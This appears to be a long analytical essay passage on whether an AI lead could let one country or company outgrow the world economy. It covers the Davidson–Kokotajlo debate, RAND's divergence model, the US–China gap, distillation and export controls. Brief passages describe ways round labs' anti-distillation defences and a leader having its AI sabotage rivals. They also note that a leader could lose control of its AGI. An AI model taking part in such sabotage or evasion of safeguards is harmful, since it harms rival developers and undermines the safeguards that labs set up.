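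Copying could undermine the argument. A larger economy grows faster only because it improves its technology faster, and technology is the part of an economy that is easiest to copy. If the follower gets the same improvements, both economies grow at the same rate, whatever their sizes.

The leader's own companies would also spread AI abroad. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, and AI would be worth much more combined with them. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching workers in Germany to build robots in their existing factories. Those robots would build the next generation there, and the German government could tax the proceeds. The Germans might keep most of the profit if several American AI companies competed for the work, but a single seller could keep most of it for itself.

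Each of these deals would benefit the two companies that made it. The rest of the world would also learn something from it without paying, and neither company would have a reason to care about that. Only the government could stop such sales, but its own companies would then lose revenue and perhaps lose their customers to Chinese companies.

Davidson therefore concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. A small group might make that effort after seizing power, if obedient AI systems ran the government and the economy for it. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. He is unsure whether anyone would try hard enough, and calls this the least certain part of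 his argument.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that the leader would need much less effort than this. Engineers who reverse-engineer a foreign product work at human speed. If AI made the leader's research 100 times as fast, these engineers would still take as long as they do now, and the product would be far out of date by the time they could make it.

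Much depends on the follower's speed. Suppose copying a product normally takes two years, and the leader progresses at 100 times the normal rate.

| Speed of the follower's copying | Time to copy | Leader's progress meanwhile, in years at the normal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 years | 200 |
| 10 times normal | about 10 weeks | 20 |
| 100 times normal | about a week | 2 |

The follower in the first row is trying to catch up with the equivalent of two centuries of invention, while in the last row it is no worse off than imitators are today.

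Kokotajlo also expected fewer secrets to leak. Once AI systems did the research, hardly any people would know the important details, and nobody could place a human spy among those systems. He thought it would be easier to stop AI systems from leaking than to stop an entire industry of people. He argued that with a head start of years, or perhaps months, even a small country such as Israel could outgrow the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. But he admitted that the United States would probably catch up quickly if it had ten times as much computing power.

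Davidson answered that copying would speed up too, because goods would travel faster, companies would adopt them faster, and AI would do the reverse engineering. Copying starts with more clues than inventing does, so there is no obvious reason AI should help it less.

Davidson and Kokotajlo had been imagining different followers. Davidson assumed the follower had AI about as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo assumed it relied on people or much worse AI. The length of the lead in AI is therefore very important, and Davidson then moved some way towards Kokotajlo's view. He guessed that a six-month lead during a rapid burst of AI progress could be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He agreed that a German company using Chinese AI that was six months behind might well be too slow to copy American products.

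But he thought the gap would close. Improvements in AI software would eventually slow down and the followers would reach roughly the same level, while the build-up of robots and factories might still have years to run. Kokotajlo expected the build-up to overlap with the leader's software advantage, so that by the time the followers had good enough AI, the leader would already own more than half of the industry that mattered for further growth.

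If the United States starts with a quarter of world output and the rest of the world doesn't grow (an assumption that favors Kokotajlo's claim), the American economy would have to double about every 16 or 17 weeks to reach half of world output within six months. Israel, which produces about 0.5% of world output, would have to double its economy about every 24 days. At one doubling a year, the rate that Davidson and Binder consider possible with current technology, the United States would need 19 months and Israel more than seven years.

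Kokotajlo seems right that the success of Japan and China is weak evidence about a follower with much worse AI, because their engineers were as capable as the ones they were copying. But his conclusion also requires an industrial build-up several times faster than the published estimates, starting almost as soon as the AI is ready. He thinks this is possible, and gives a chance of between 5% and 50% that superintelligent AI could design and build something like self-copying nanotechnology in under three months. Davidson thinks it is hard to know whether doubling times would fall below three months that soon.

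Another answer, from Kokotajlo, is that the leader wouldn't leave its rivals alone. If it could see them catching up in six months, it would ask its AI systems for ways to slow them down. This might well work, but the leader would no longer be winning by peaceful growth, which is what made the idea of outgrowing the world interesting. A rival that detected the sabotage could also strike back while it still had the means.

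### Could a single company do it?

A leading company could refuse sales that would help its competitors more easily than a leading country could, because a country contains thousands of firms that want to sell to foreigners. But the company would start with far fewer factories. In his Forethought essay, Davidson calls the idea of a company outgrowing the rest of the world unlikely but "surprisingly plausible".

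The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might automate AI research before anyone else and use its lead to buy most of the world's AI computing power. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. If this worked, the company would control nearly all the world's intellectual labour, because AI systems would soon do far more thinking than people.

Thinking does not produce goods without machines, so the company would also need more physical capital than everyone else put together. Davidson estimates the world's stock at about $400 trillion, or four times world output. No company could buy that much. Spending $1 trillion a year would exceed what the American government spends on physical capital, yet it would buy only a tiny share of the total. The company would have to buy a little capital and use it to build much more before its monopoly ended.

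Davidson supposes that one country or company has $1 trillion of capital and nine months to grow it. If the capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion, which is more than the rest of the world has. If it doubles once a year, as he and Hadshar expect soon after AGI, it reaches about $1.7 trillion.

The $400 trillion target may be too high, because a capital stock of four times output normally includes houses, offices and roads, which are little use for building robots. But even if the company needed only a tenth as much, its capital would still have to double about every seven weeks.

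Other companies could also demand a share. ASML could refuse to help the leader and wait a few months for the leader's nearest competitor, so it might be able to claim a large part of the profit from any new chip-making machine. Kokotajlo thought a company with superintelligent AI could get around this by buying ASML, hacking it or hiring away its suppliers and staff. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, since much of what ASML knows is in people's heads or on computers with no internet connection. He expected replacing that knowledge to take many months, most of the time the leader has.

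Governments are probably a bigger obstacle. A company whose industrial capacity doubled every month could soon make weapons on a scale no state could ignore, and its own government would have strong reasons to step in. In Davidson's scenario, the company would have to hold off that intervention through lobbying and the courts during the same months that the danger became obvious.

He originally bet against monthly doubling immediately after AGI. In a note added later, he wrote that he had started the nine months too early, and that they should begin when the rapid improvement in AI software is mostly over. By then the company would have far better AI than when it reached AGI, and would have had more time to experiment with robots. That makes monthly doubling easier to believe, so he now considers the scenario more plausible than he did.

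In the discussion that followed, Davidson also made the other assumptions less generous. A nine-month lead seemed long to him, and $1 trillion seemed too much to spend in that time, so he suggested six months and about $250 billion, with capital doubling monthly at first and then faster. Doubling $250 billion every month for six months gives $16 trillion. To reach $400 trillion in six months, capital would have to double every 17 days on average. Davidson said he would still bet against the company.

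## When does a lead widen instead of fading?

Davidson's leader pulls away because its economy is bigger. A lead could also widen between economies of the same size, if being ahead this year helps the leader get further ahead next year. Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for RAND, uses a mathematical model to work out when that would happen.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. The leader begins with a first-mover advantage, which is a temporary lead in AI capability, use or hardware. This becomes a decisive economic advantage if the lead, even a tiny one, keeps growing after its original cause has gone. A huge lead that is shrinking does not count.

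### Three gaps that feed one another

Sytsma tracks three gaps between the blocs. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is, and the deployment gap is how much more AI labour its economy uses. The hardware gap is how much more the leader has of the chips, data centres and energy needed to run AI.

He measures the gaps as logarithms. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, and a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. Doubling the gap squares the ratio, so a leader that had 4 times as much would then have 16 times as much. When the gap grows steadily, the ratio therefore grows faster and faster.

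If x, z and h are the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, and y is the gap in income per person, the yearly changes are

change in x = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start. They widen the gap between the blocs for somewhere between 3 and 24 months, then fade.

Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks when nothing else affects it. If λ is negative, the gap fades as the follower copies and invests. A λx of −0.14, for example, halves the technology gap in about five years. If λx is positive, the technology gap widens on its own, because better AI makes the leader better at improving AI. RAND uses a positive λx to represent an intelligence explosion, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own progress.

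The other letters describe how the gaps affect one another. Better technology leads to wider use (ρ), and wider use provides experience that improves the technology (β). A richer bloc can also buy more hardware (μ). But the leader learns only from AI it can run, so the first equation uses the smaller of z and h. If the deployment gap grows larger than the hardware gap, τ pulls it back.

Without these connections, even a permanent advantage in research would not make the gap grow forever. Suppose the leader's own research gains 5 points a year on the follower's, and copying closes a quarter of the gap each year. When the gap reaches 20 points, copying closes 5 points a year, so the gap stays at 20 points. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, also finds that the gap stops growing, using a separate model of a leader and a follower who do research at constant speeds.

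### How a lead can widen without an intelligence explosion

Suppose hardware is plentiful, and both the technology gap and the deployment gap would fade if left alone. A technology gap of x adds ρx to the deployment gap every year. The deployment gap grows until its own fading cancels this, at ρx/|λz|. At that size, it adds βρx/|λz| to the technology gap each year, while copying removes |λx|x. The lead widens if more is added than removed, which means

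βρ > λxλz

RAND calls this loop the development flywheel. The leader uses more AI, learns from using it, and can then use it even more widely. The lead can widen even while the technology leaks to the follower, as long as it leaks more slowly than the leader learns.

If hardware is scarce, the leader cannot use more AI until it has more machines to run it on. It has to spend some of its extra income on hardware first. The same reasoning then gives

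βμ > λx(λh + μ)

A chip shortage slows the leader but can also protect it, because the poorer follower has less money to spend on getting around the shortage. RAND calls this a hardware-reinvestment moat.

RAND illustrates the model with several cases. In "Scaling wall," progress stalls and leads disappear quickly. "Stable gap" has moderate copying and moderate feedback, while "Development flywheel" has fast copying and very strong feedback. None of these three has an intelligence explosion. Here is how the three compare on both tests.

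| Case | Plentiful hardware: βρ against λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625: fades | 0.0005 against 0.06: fades |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: widens | 0.01 against 0.015: fades |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: widens | 0.09 against 0.02: widens |

In "Stable gap", whether the lead widens or fades depends on whether the leader can get enough hardware. With the same technology and speed of copying, the lead grows without limit if hardware is plentiful and fades if it is scarce.

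But solving the equations for the scarce case shows that the gap shrinks by only about 2% a year, so it takes more than 30 years to halve. About two thirds of it would be left after 20 years, which most people would call a lasting advantage even though the lead fails the test for a decisive one.

The lead widens in both columns for "Development flywheel", but much faster when hardware is plentiful. With scarce hardware, the gap eventually doubles about every four and a half years. Each doubling squares the ratio between leader and follower, so a leader twice as rich as its follower would be 4 times as rich after the first doubling, 16 times after the second and 256 times after the third, less than 14 years later. With plentiful hardware, the gap would double every year, and the ratio would be too large to be meaningful within a decade. No real economy could do that, so the equations are more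 useful for determining whether a lead widens than for estimating by how much.

The feedback in this case is also extremely strong. With β at 0.9, a leader that uses twice as much AI as its follower gains about 87% on the follower's technology in a single year, just from the extra experience. In "Stable gap", where β is 0.2, the same leader gains about 15%, which still seems like a lot for experience alone. Nobody has measured either number for AGI, since it does not exist yet.

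### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Because the true values are unknown, Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated the two blocs over 20 years. He did this 4,000 times, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. Investment responded quickly to new opportunities in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

Some of the ranges have a basis in history. The rate at which the deployment gap fades is based on the spread of smartphones, which took about four years to go from 10% to 50% of people. The rate for hardware is based on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. For μ, the lower end reflects today's spending on cloud computing, a few tenths of a percent of world output, and the upper end assumes a wartime effort of 10%. But β and ρ run from 0 to 1 because there was no evidence to narrow them.

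The shortest and longest head starts gave these results.

| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead widens, but stays below 100 times | Leader becomes at least 100 times as rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A hundredfold gap would give the leader about 99% of the two blocs' combined output if their populations were equal. To open that gap from parity in 20 years, the leader's income would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. RAND adds that if the leader at that point spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending.

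Leads in the middle group counted as decisive because they were widening, but after 20 years the average leader was only about 30% richer than its follower. Many people living in such a world would probably see the lead as a modest one-off gain.

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but had almost no effect on whether the lead widened. About a fifth of leads faded however long the head start was. Slow investment mostly just delayed the outcome. These results fit the earlier arithmetic on relative shares.

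The head starts are generous. At the top of the range, a two-year head start gives the leader more than seven times the follower's technology, and equally large leads in deployment and hardware. At the average value, a three-month head start would make the leader's technology only about 13% better before any feedback. Roughly 40% of the runs with a three-month head start still produced a hundredfold gap, so generous head starts cannot explain most of the result.

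### How the assumptions shaped the result

In these runs, a lead usually widened because λx was positive, meaning that the leader's technology gap fed itself. This was true of 1,942 (96%) of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Another 80 reached it through the hardware loop, and only two through the development flywheel. Flywheels were rare because a leader that kept expanding its use of AI soon ran short of hardware. RAND's plain-language summary of the work gives a median of about 10 years to reach the hundredfold gap with an intelligence explosion, and about 14.5 years without one.

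Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62.5% of the runs, which means those runs had an intelligence explosion. With the other ranges he used, any positive λx makes the lead widen, because the right-hand side of each test becomes negative while the left-hand side cannot. His choice of ranges therefore guaranteed that the lead would widen in well over half the runs.

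The 39% to 62% is therefore the share of a chosen set of numbers that results in AGI making one bloc 100 times as rich as another, not the probability that this will happen. Sytsma similarly warns against reading the findings as a forecast, but a figure like "about half" is easy to quote without the warning.

About 2,500 of his runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those, or 78%, reached the hundredfold gap. About 1,500 should have had a negative λx, and 82 of those, or roughly 5%, reached it. Readers can test other assumptions about how likely self-reinforcement is by weighting these two rates accordingly.

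| Assumed chance that the technology gap feeds itself | Resulting share of hundredfold gaps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (the simulations) | 51% |
| 100% | 78% |

These shares still depend on all the other ranges, so they aren't proper probabilities either. But they show that someone who doubts an intelligence explosion should find the simulations fairly reassuring about extreme outcomes, though less so about milder ones. Only about 21% of all runs converged, so the lead must still have been widening in more than 40% of the runs without an explosion.

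The 96% also needs careful interpretation, because RAND counts a run as an intelligence explosion whenever λx is above zero, however slightly. At 0.01, this loop alone would take about 70 years to double the technology gap. If such a run produced a hundredfold gap, the other loops must have caused most of it.

### Where the 0.50 came from

No historical record exists of AI speeding up its own development for years, so Sytsma had to construct the upper limit for λx. He started with Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's estimate that recent progress in AI software was equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, a continuous growth rate of about 1.4 a year. They thought that automating AI research might make progress three to six times as fast, and Sytsma used four.

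If only the leader has automated research, its software improves by an extra three times 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumed that half of this matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives as a gap after the follower has copied what it can. Multiplying these together gives

0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

which he rounded down to 0.50. For the half, he cites research that attributes 40% to 60% of progress at the frontier of AI to better algorithms. He offers no comparable evidence for the quarter, which is a guess about exactly what people disagree on, namely how much of its advantage a leader could keep.

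The results also depend on the speed-up. With a factor of three instead of four, the limit would be 0.35, and about 54% of the draws would have been positive. With a factor of six, the limit would be about 0.88, and 74% would have been positive.

There is another problem with how the model uses this number. The calculation gives the same rate of pulling away however far ahead the leader already is, but in the equations λx multiplies the size of the existing gap. The two rates agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

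Suppose the leader starts with technology 10% better than the follower's. If it pulls away at a steady 0.50 a year, its technology is about 160 times as good after ten years. If 0.50 multiplies the gap instead, the leader gains much less in the first year, but after ten years its technology is more than a million times as good. The estimates from Eth and Davidson support something like the first path, but the model uses the second. This mismatch is a good reason not to trust the sizes of the model's gaps, though it doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is impossible or that its lead would fade.

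The gap could also fade faster than the simulations allow. At their lower limit of −0.30, the technology gap takes about 2.3 years to halve. Gan assumes, for illustration, that copying closes about 10.6% of the gap in AI capability every month, which would halve it in about six and a half months if the leader had no other advantage. Gan chose this rate to fit a scenario in which the follower starts six months behind and would need a year to catch a leader that stopped completely, and did not estimate it from data. The two models also measure capability differently, so the comparison is rough.

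Even so, fading at that speed (a λx of about −1.28) would change some of the results. The lead in "Stable gap" would fade even with plentiful hardware (0.08 against 0.19), and the lead in "Development flywheel" would fade when hardware was scarce (0.09 against 0.13). The flywheel lead would still widen with plentiful hardware, but leaders in the simulations rarely had plentiful hardware for long. If followers can copy AI within months, the case for a widening lead without an intelligence explosion is quite weak.

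### Could a follower still stop it?

Sytsma took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, went back to the moment when the leader first became five times as rich, and let the follower respond. He tried two policies. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's advanced chips and supply chains to slow its research and hardware production. Ecosystem containment tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries through technical standards and government purchasing rules.

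| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, with an intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gap avoided, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against the hardware loop because it weakens several parts of the loop at once. In "Development flywheel" with scarce hardware, strong denial cuts the left side of the test from 0.09 to about 0.044 and raises the right side from 0.02 to about 0.042. The lead still widens, but so slowly that the gap would take more than a century to double.

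In an intelligence explosion, restricting the leader's hardware mostly delays the consequences, because the lead grows through research that speeds up further research. Where strong restrictions failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, they delayed it by an average of 1.3 years.

But this failure is partly a result of how the simulations are designed. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, while in the explosion cases λx starts anywhere between 0 and 0.50. In most of them it stays well above zero whatever the follower does. The simulations include no policy that stops the self-improvement, such as an enforced agreement to pause AI research, and none in which the follower steals the leader's best system. So the 11.5% is weak evidence about whether a determined follower would be helpless.

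The 92.8% has its own weakness, which is that it rests on only about 80 runs.

RAND's summary says that weak early action works better than strong late action. This seems broadly right for an intelligence explosion, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower began early. It fits the other cases less well, because a strong response there succeeded about three times as often as a weak one when both came at the fivefold point, and strong denial was only slightly less effective when the follower began somewhat later.

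It is also unclear how many followers could do any of this. In practice, the United States restricts chip exports to countries that are behind it. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income would need to control something the leader could not make or buy elsewhere. The Netherlands has such control through ASML, at least for now, but few other countries have anything like it. If a follower waited until the leader was five times as rich, the leader would also have years to find substitutes.

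### What could stop the gap from growing

The model holds its feedbacks constant for 20 years. That is hard to believe of an intelligence explosion if improvements in AI software eventually slow down, as Davidson expects. Suppose a leader is 20% ahead in technology when λx rises to 0.50 for two years, and that nothing else affects the gap. Its lead grows to about 64%. If λx then falls to −0.14, the lead shrinks to about 28% over the next five years. An explosion that ends gives the leader only a large first-mover advantage, unless the leader uses it to start one of the other loops or to take something it can keep.

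Catching up might also get easier as the gap grows, since a follower that is far behind has more to copy. RAND concedes in a footnote that this would make divergence less common. Where leads still widened, the gap would eventually level off at a very large but finite size.

How large the lead grows depends on how quickly catching up gets easier, and Sytsma gives no estimate. If copying cancelled the feedback once the leader was three times as rich, the lead would stop growing there and perhaps last for generations. If that took a hundredfold gap, the limit described in the footnote would barely help the follower. Kokotajlo's argument about slow copying even counts against the footnote.

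RAND's summary describes a decisive economic advantage as an irreversible change, but the full report says that the advantage need not be permanent and that competition can shift back. The full report's definition also makes an exception for large outside shocks.

People could also remain a bottleneck. Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, but relaxes this in an appendix. He finds that a lead in deployment then adds less to income while people still matter, but that the difference disappears as AI becomes dominant. This is true if the elasticity of substitution between AI and people is above 1. Below 1, human work limits output and the difference grows. At an elasticity of 0.5, when AI supplies ten times as much work as people, a further 1% of AI work raises effective labour by only about 0.09%. A leader could then be far ahead in its use of AI but earn little extra income,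 leaving too little money for the hardware loop.

### Other countries and accidents

The model has only two blocs, and neither can gain allies. Three rivals that each had half the leader's hardware would together have 50% more than the leader, if they were willing to pool it. Alliances could also help the leader, particularly if its partners controlled supplies that the follower needed. RAND acknowledges that the model omits third parties and alliances, and it isn't obvious which side the omission favours.

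The model also mostly leaves out trade. Its λ terms include the spread of technology in a general way, but countries don't buy or sell goods abroad. If the leader exported the products of its AI, the follower could become richer without building its own. RAND notes that this might reduce the follower's reasons to develop AI at home. The income gap might then narrow while the technology gap widened and the follower became more dependent on the leader.

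The model also assumes that AGI reliably does what its operators intend. This is a strong assumption for any leader, and a stronger one during an intelligence explosion, because the leader would be handing more and more of its research to systems that people have had little time to test. If the leader lost control of its AI, the follower's share of world income might no longer matter.

Less extreme failures could change who wins. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries are competing over the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose AI adds 10% a year to the leader's income but its failures cost 4%, while a more careful follower gains 8% and loses 1%. The follower grows faster, 7% against 6%, despite having worse AI. Jackson thinks even a modest advantage in dealing with accidents could compound, so a well-prepared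 country might overtake the early leader.

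## How large are today's leads, and how long do they last?

RAND had to guess how quickly a lead in AGI would grow or fade, but researchers can measure some of the leads in today's AI. The best model usually loses first place within weeks, and Chinese developers stay within months of American ones. But American companies have far more computing power, and that gap looks much harder to close.

### Seven weeks at the top

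The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that by the middle of 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, and the median model had stayed on top for about seven weeks. The longest lead after GPT-4's was just over three months, held by OpenAI's o1.

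No company has kept the best model for long, but the United States has stayed ahead of other countries. In data that run to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, so those seven-week leads were all between American companies.

Models that anyone can download and run are also close behind. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model in Epoch's table to beat that score, came out five months earlier. But the scores are rough, and Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, is wider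 than the average 8-point gap.

Older capabilities also become cheap quickly. The price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard test of knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. The competition that lowered prices has continued since, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* mentions aggressive price cuts by OpenAI in 2026. Price cuts like these pass most of an invention's value to customers, as Nordhaus found for earlier technologies.

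### How far behind is China?

Published estimates of today's leads range from "almost level" to "most of a year", largely because some people measure the gap as a percentage and others in months.

The US lead over China looks tiny in percentage terms. The Next Web (2026) reported Stanford's figure of 2.7% for March 2026, based on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Bloomberg Intelligence found a "record-low" gap of 6% in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3%, also as the lowest on record. Stanford's March figure was already below Bloomberg's record low for June, probably because the two used different scales.

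The percentage gap between two Arena scores means very little. The top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese one 1,464. By the usual formula for such ratings, this 39-point difference means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every score wouldn't change those preferences, but it would shrink the gap from 2.7% to 1.6%.

The American lead is easier to interpret as the number of months since an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model. Epoch's average since 2023 is seven months, with a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, across dozens of tests. Both figures rely on release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) adds about two months because American companies often hold back their best models for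 a while, and there is evidence that Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

The best current estimate is therefore a gap of six or seven months between released models, and perhaps eight or nine between the best models each side has built. Epoch's result for open models suggests a smaller gap. Most of the best open models are Chinese, so if open models were four months behind in early 2026, Chinese models as a whole can't have been much further behind. The gap may have narrowed for a time, or the index may be too noisy to distinguish four months from seven.

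The gap might also grow soon. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as American restrictions on chips and copying tighten. Larger gaps in particular skills may also not show up in general tests. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, a summary for investors, mentions a joint American and British assessment that found Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 much worse at hacking than the latest American models.

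### How followers keep up with so few chips

American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, even after counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated from past progress that this should produce a lead of about 13 months, or roughly three months for each doubling of computing power. The real lead is about half the predicted 13 months.

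The institute's explanation is distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. A developer sends the better model a huge number of questions, often through accounts that hide who is asking, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This costs much less than discovering independently how to produce good answers. The institute estimates that distillation recovers about six and a half of the 13 months, but it had little evidence, some of which came from DeepSeek's own distillation experiments with its R1 model.

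Chinese developers have collected exchanges with American models on a large scale, if the American companies are right. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic accused Chinese developers in February 2026 of collecting about 16 million exchanges with its models, with MiniMax accounting for 13 million. A later alleged campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million. China's embassy has called similar accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded, according to Heffernan.

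Distillation is only one advantage of being second. American researchers publish papers and blog posts about methods that work, so followers can skip many of the experiments that failed. Followers can also save money by waiting. The leading laboratories pay high prices for new sets of practice tasks for training, and the sellers often offer the same tasks to others for much less a few months later. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 or 14 months behind without any of this help.

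A follower could also steal a model's weights, which would give it the whole model and let it catch up in a day with everything the leader had learned up to that point. ChinaTalk lists theft among the ways followers benefit but doesn't estimate how much it helps them. Its effect is hard to average because one success could matter more than years of distillation.

Cutting off distillation would widen the gap less if the institute is wrong about the cause and Chinese engineers are simply better at getting results out of few chips. ChinaTalk rejects this explanation, citing an argument by Epoch's Anson Ho that companies with little computing power have no obvious advantage in finding more efficient methods. They can't run as many experiments, and any tricks they publish also help the Americans. This argument is reasonable but untested, because nobody has observed Chinese AI without access to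 American AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect people who collect it to train their own models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these defences have cut the data such people collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning 54% of the time and now succeed less than 1% of the time. Both companies are reporting on their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them.

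ChinaTalk describes some of those ways. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Programming is particularly hard to protect because a customer has to see which files the AI edits and which commands it runs. A follower can record those actions and run the code to check whether they worked.

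### What a delayed release does to the gap

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes how Anthropic let selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before releasing it to the public. If American companies hold back more of their best models, or do so for longer, comparisons of released models will become less informative.

Suppose an American company finishes a model and releases it two months later, and a Chinese company matches it seven months after that. The gap between released models is seven months and the true gap is nine. The American company then decides to wait six months before each release instead of two.

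| | Gap between released models | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 7 months | 9 months |
| After it, if the follower depends on released models | 7 months | 13 months |
| After it, if the follower doesn't need them | 3 months | 9 months |

In the last row, newspapers would report that China had caught up by four months even though its AI had not changed. In the row above it, the true lead would grow by four months, but nobody outside the companies would see it. ChinaTalk expects a result closer to the middle row because it thinks Chinese developers rely heavily on American releases. It also argues that delaying releases for safety tests might widen America's true lead.

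### Computing power and export controls

Huawei runs a large data centre in Inner Mongolia on its own AI chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and projects the equivalent of 141,000 by early 2028. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times the Huawei site's current computing power.

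The United States restricts exports to China of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. As a result, Huawei struggles to get enough fast memory for its chips and to make each chip powerful. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories produce more memory. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Together, these changes would reduce the total computing power of Nvidia's output from about 200 times Huawei's to about 100 times, leaving Huawei with about 1% of Nvidia's total. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, it would reach only 11%.

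This is the best evidence that one country can hold on to a lead in something AI needs, but the lead depends on export controls, which a government can change. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that supports the controls, estimated that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would get more AI computing power than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the sale would add as much computing power as 37 data centres the size of Huawei's.

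Chinese companies have fewer chips partly because of the controls and partly because they are short of capital, as Kyle Chan told a House of Representatives committee in April 2026. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs projected that the largest American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on infrastructure and other capital in 2026, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. Chinese companies would therefore still have less money to spend on chips if the controls ended now.

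Anthropic claims that stricter controls and action against distillation could "lock in" an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit from both measures because they would hurt its competitors. ChinaTalk's figure of 13 or 14 months supports the low end of this range, but a two-year lead would require a further change, such as Chinese companies losing the chips they rent abroad.

### Are the richest laboratories pulling away?

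Money could entrench a lead if the laboratory with the best model earns the most, buys the most computing power and uses it to build the best model again. Anthropic's recent growth looks a lot like this. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, citing the company's share prospectus, reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.58 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, revenue was almost $17 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in that quarter at nearly $10 billion, equal to well over half of its revenue.

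OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, according to an unnamed person quoted by The Straits Times, though OpenAI declined to comment. OpenAI and Anthropic have counted revenue differently in the past, so the comparison is rough. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

But neither company's position looks secure. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and that it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. In mid-November The Straits Times described OpenAI as having regained momentum. Three weeks later, EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that OpenAI's sales had not grown for two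 months and were running nearly 20% below its projections for the quarter.

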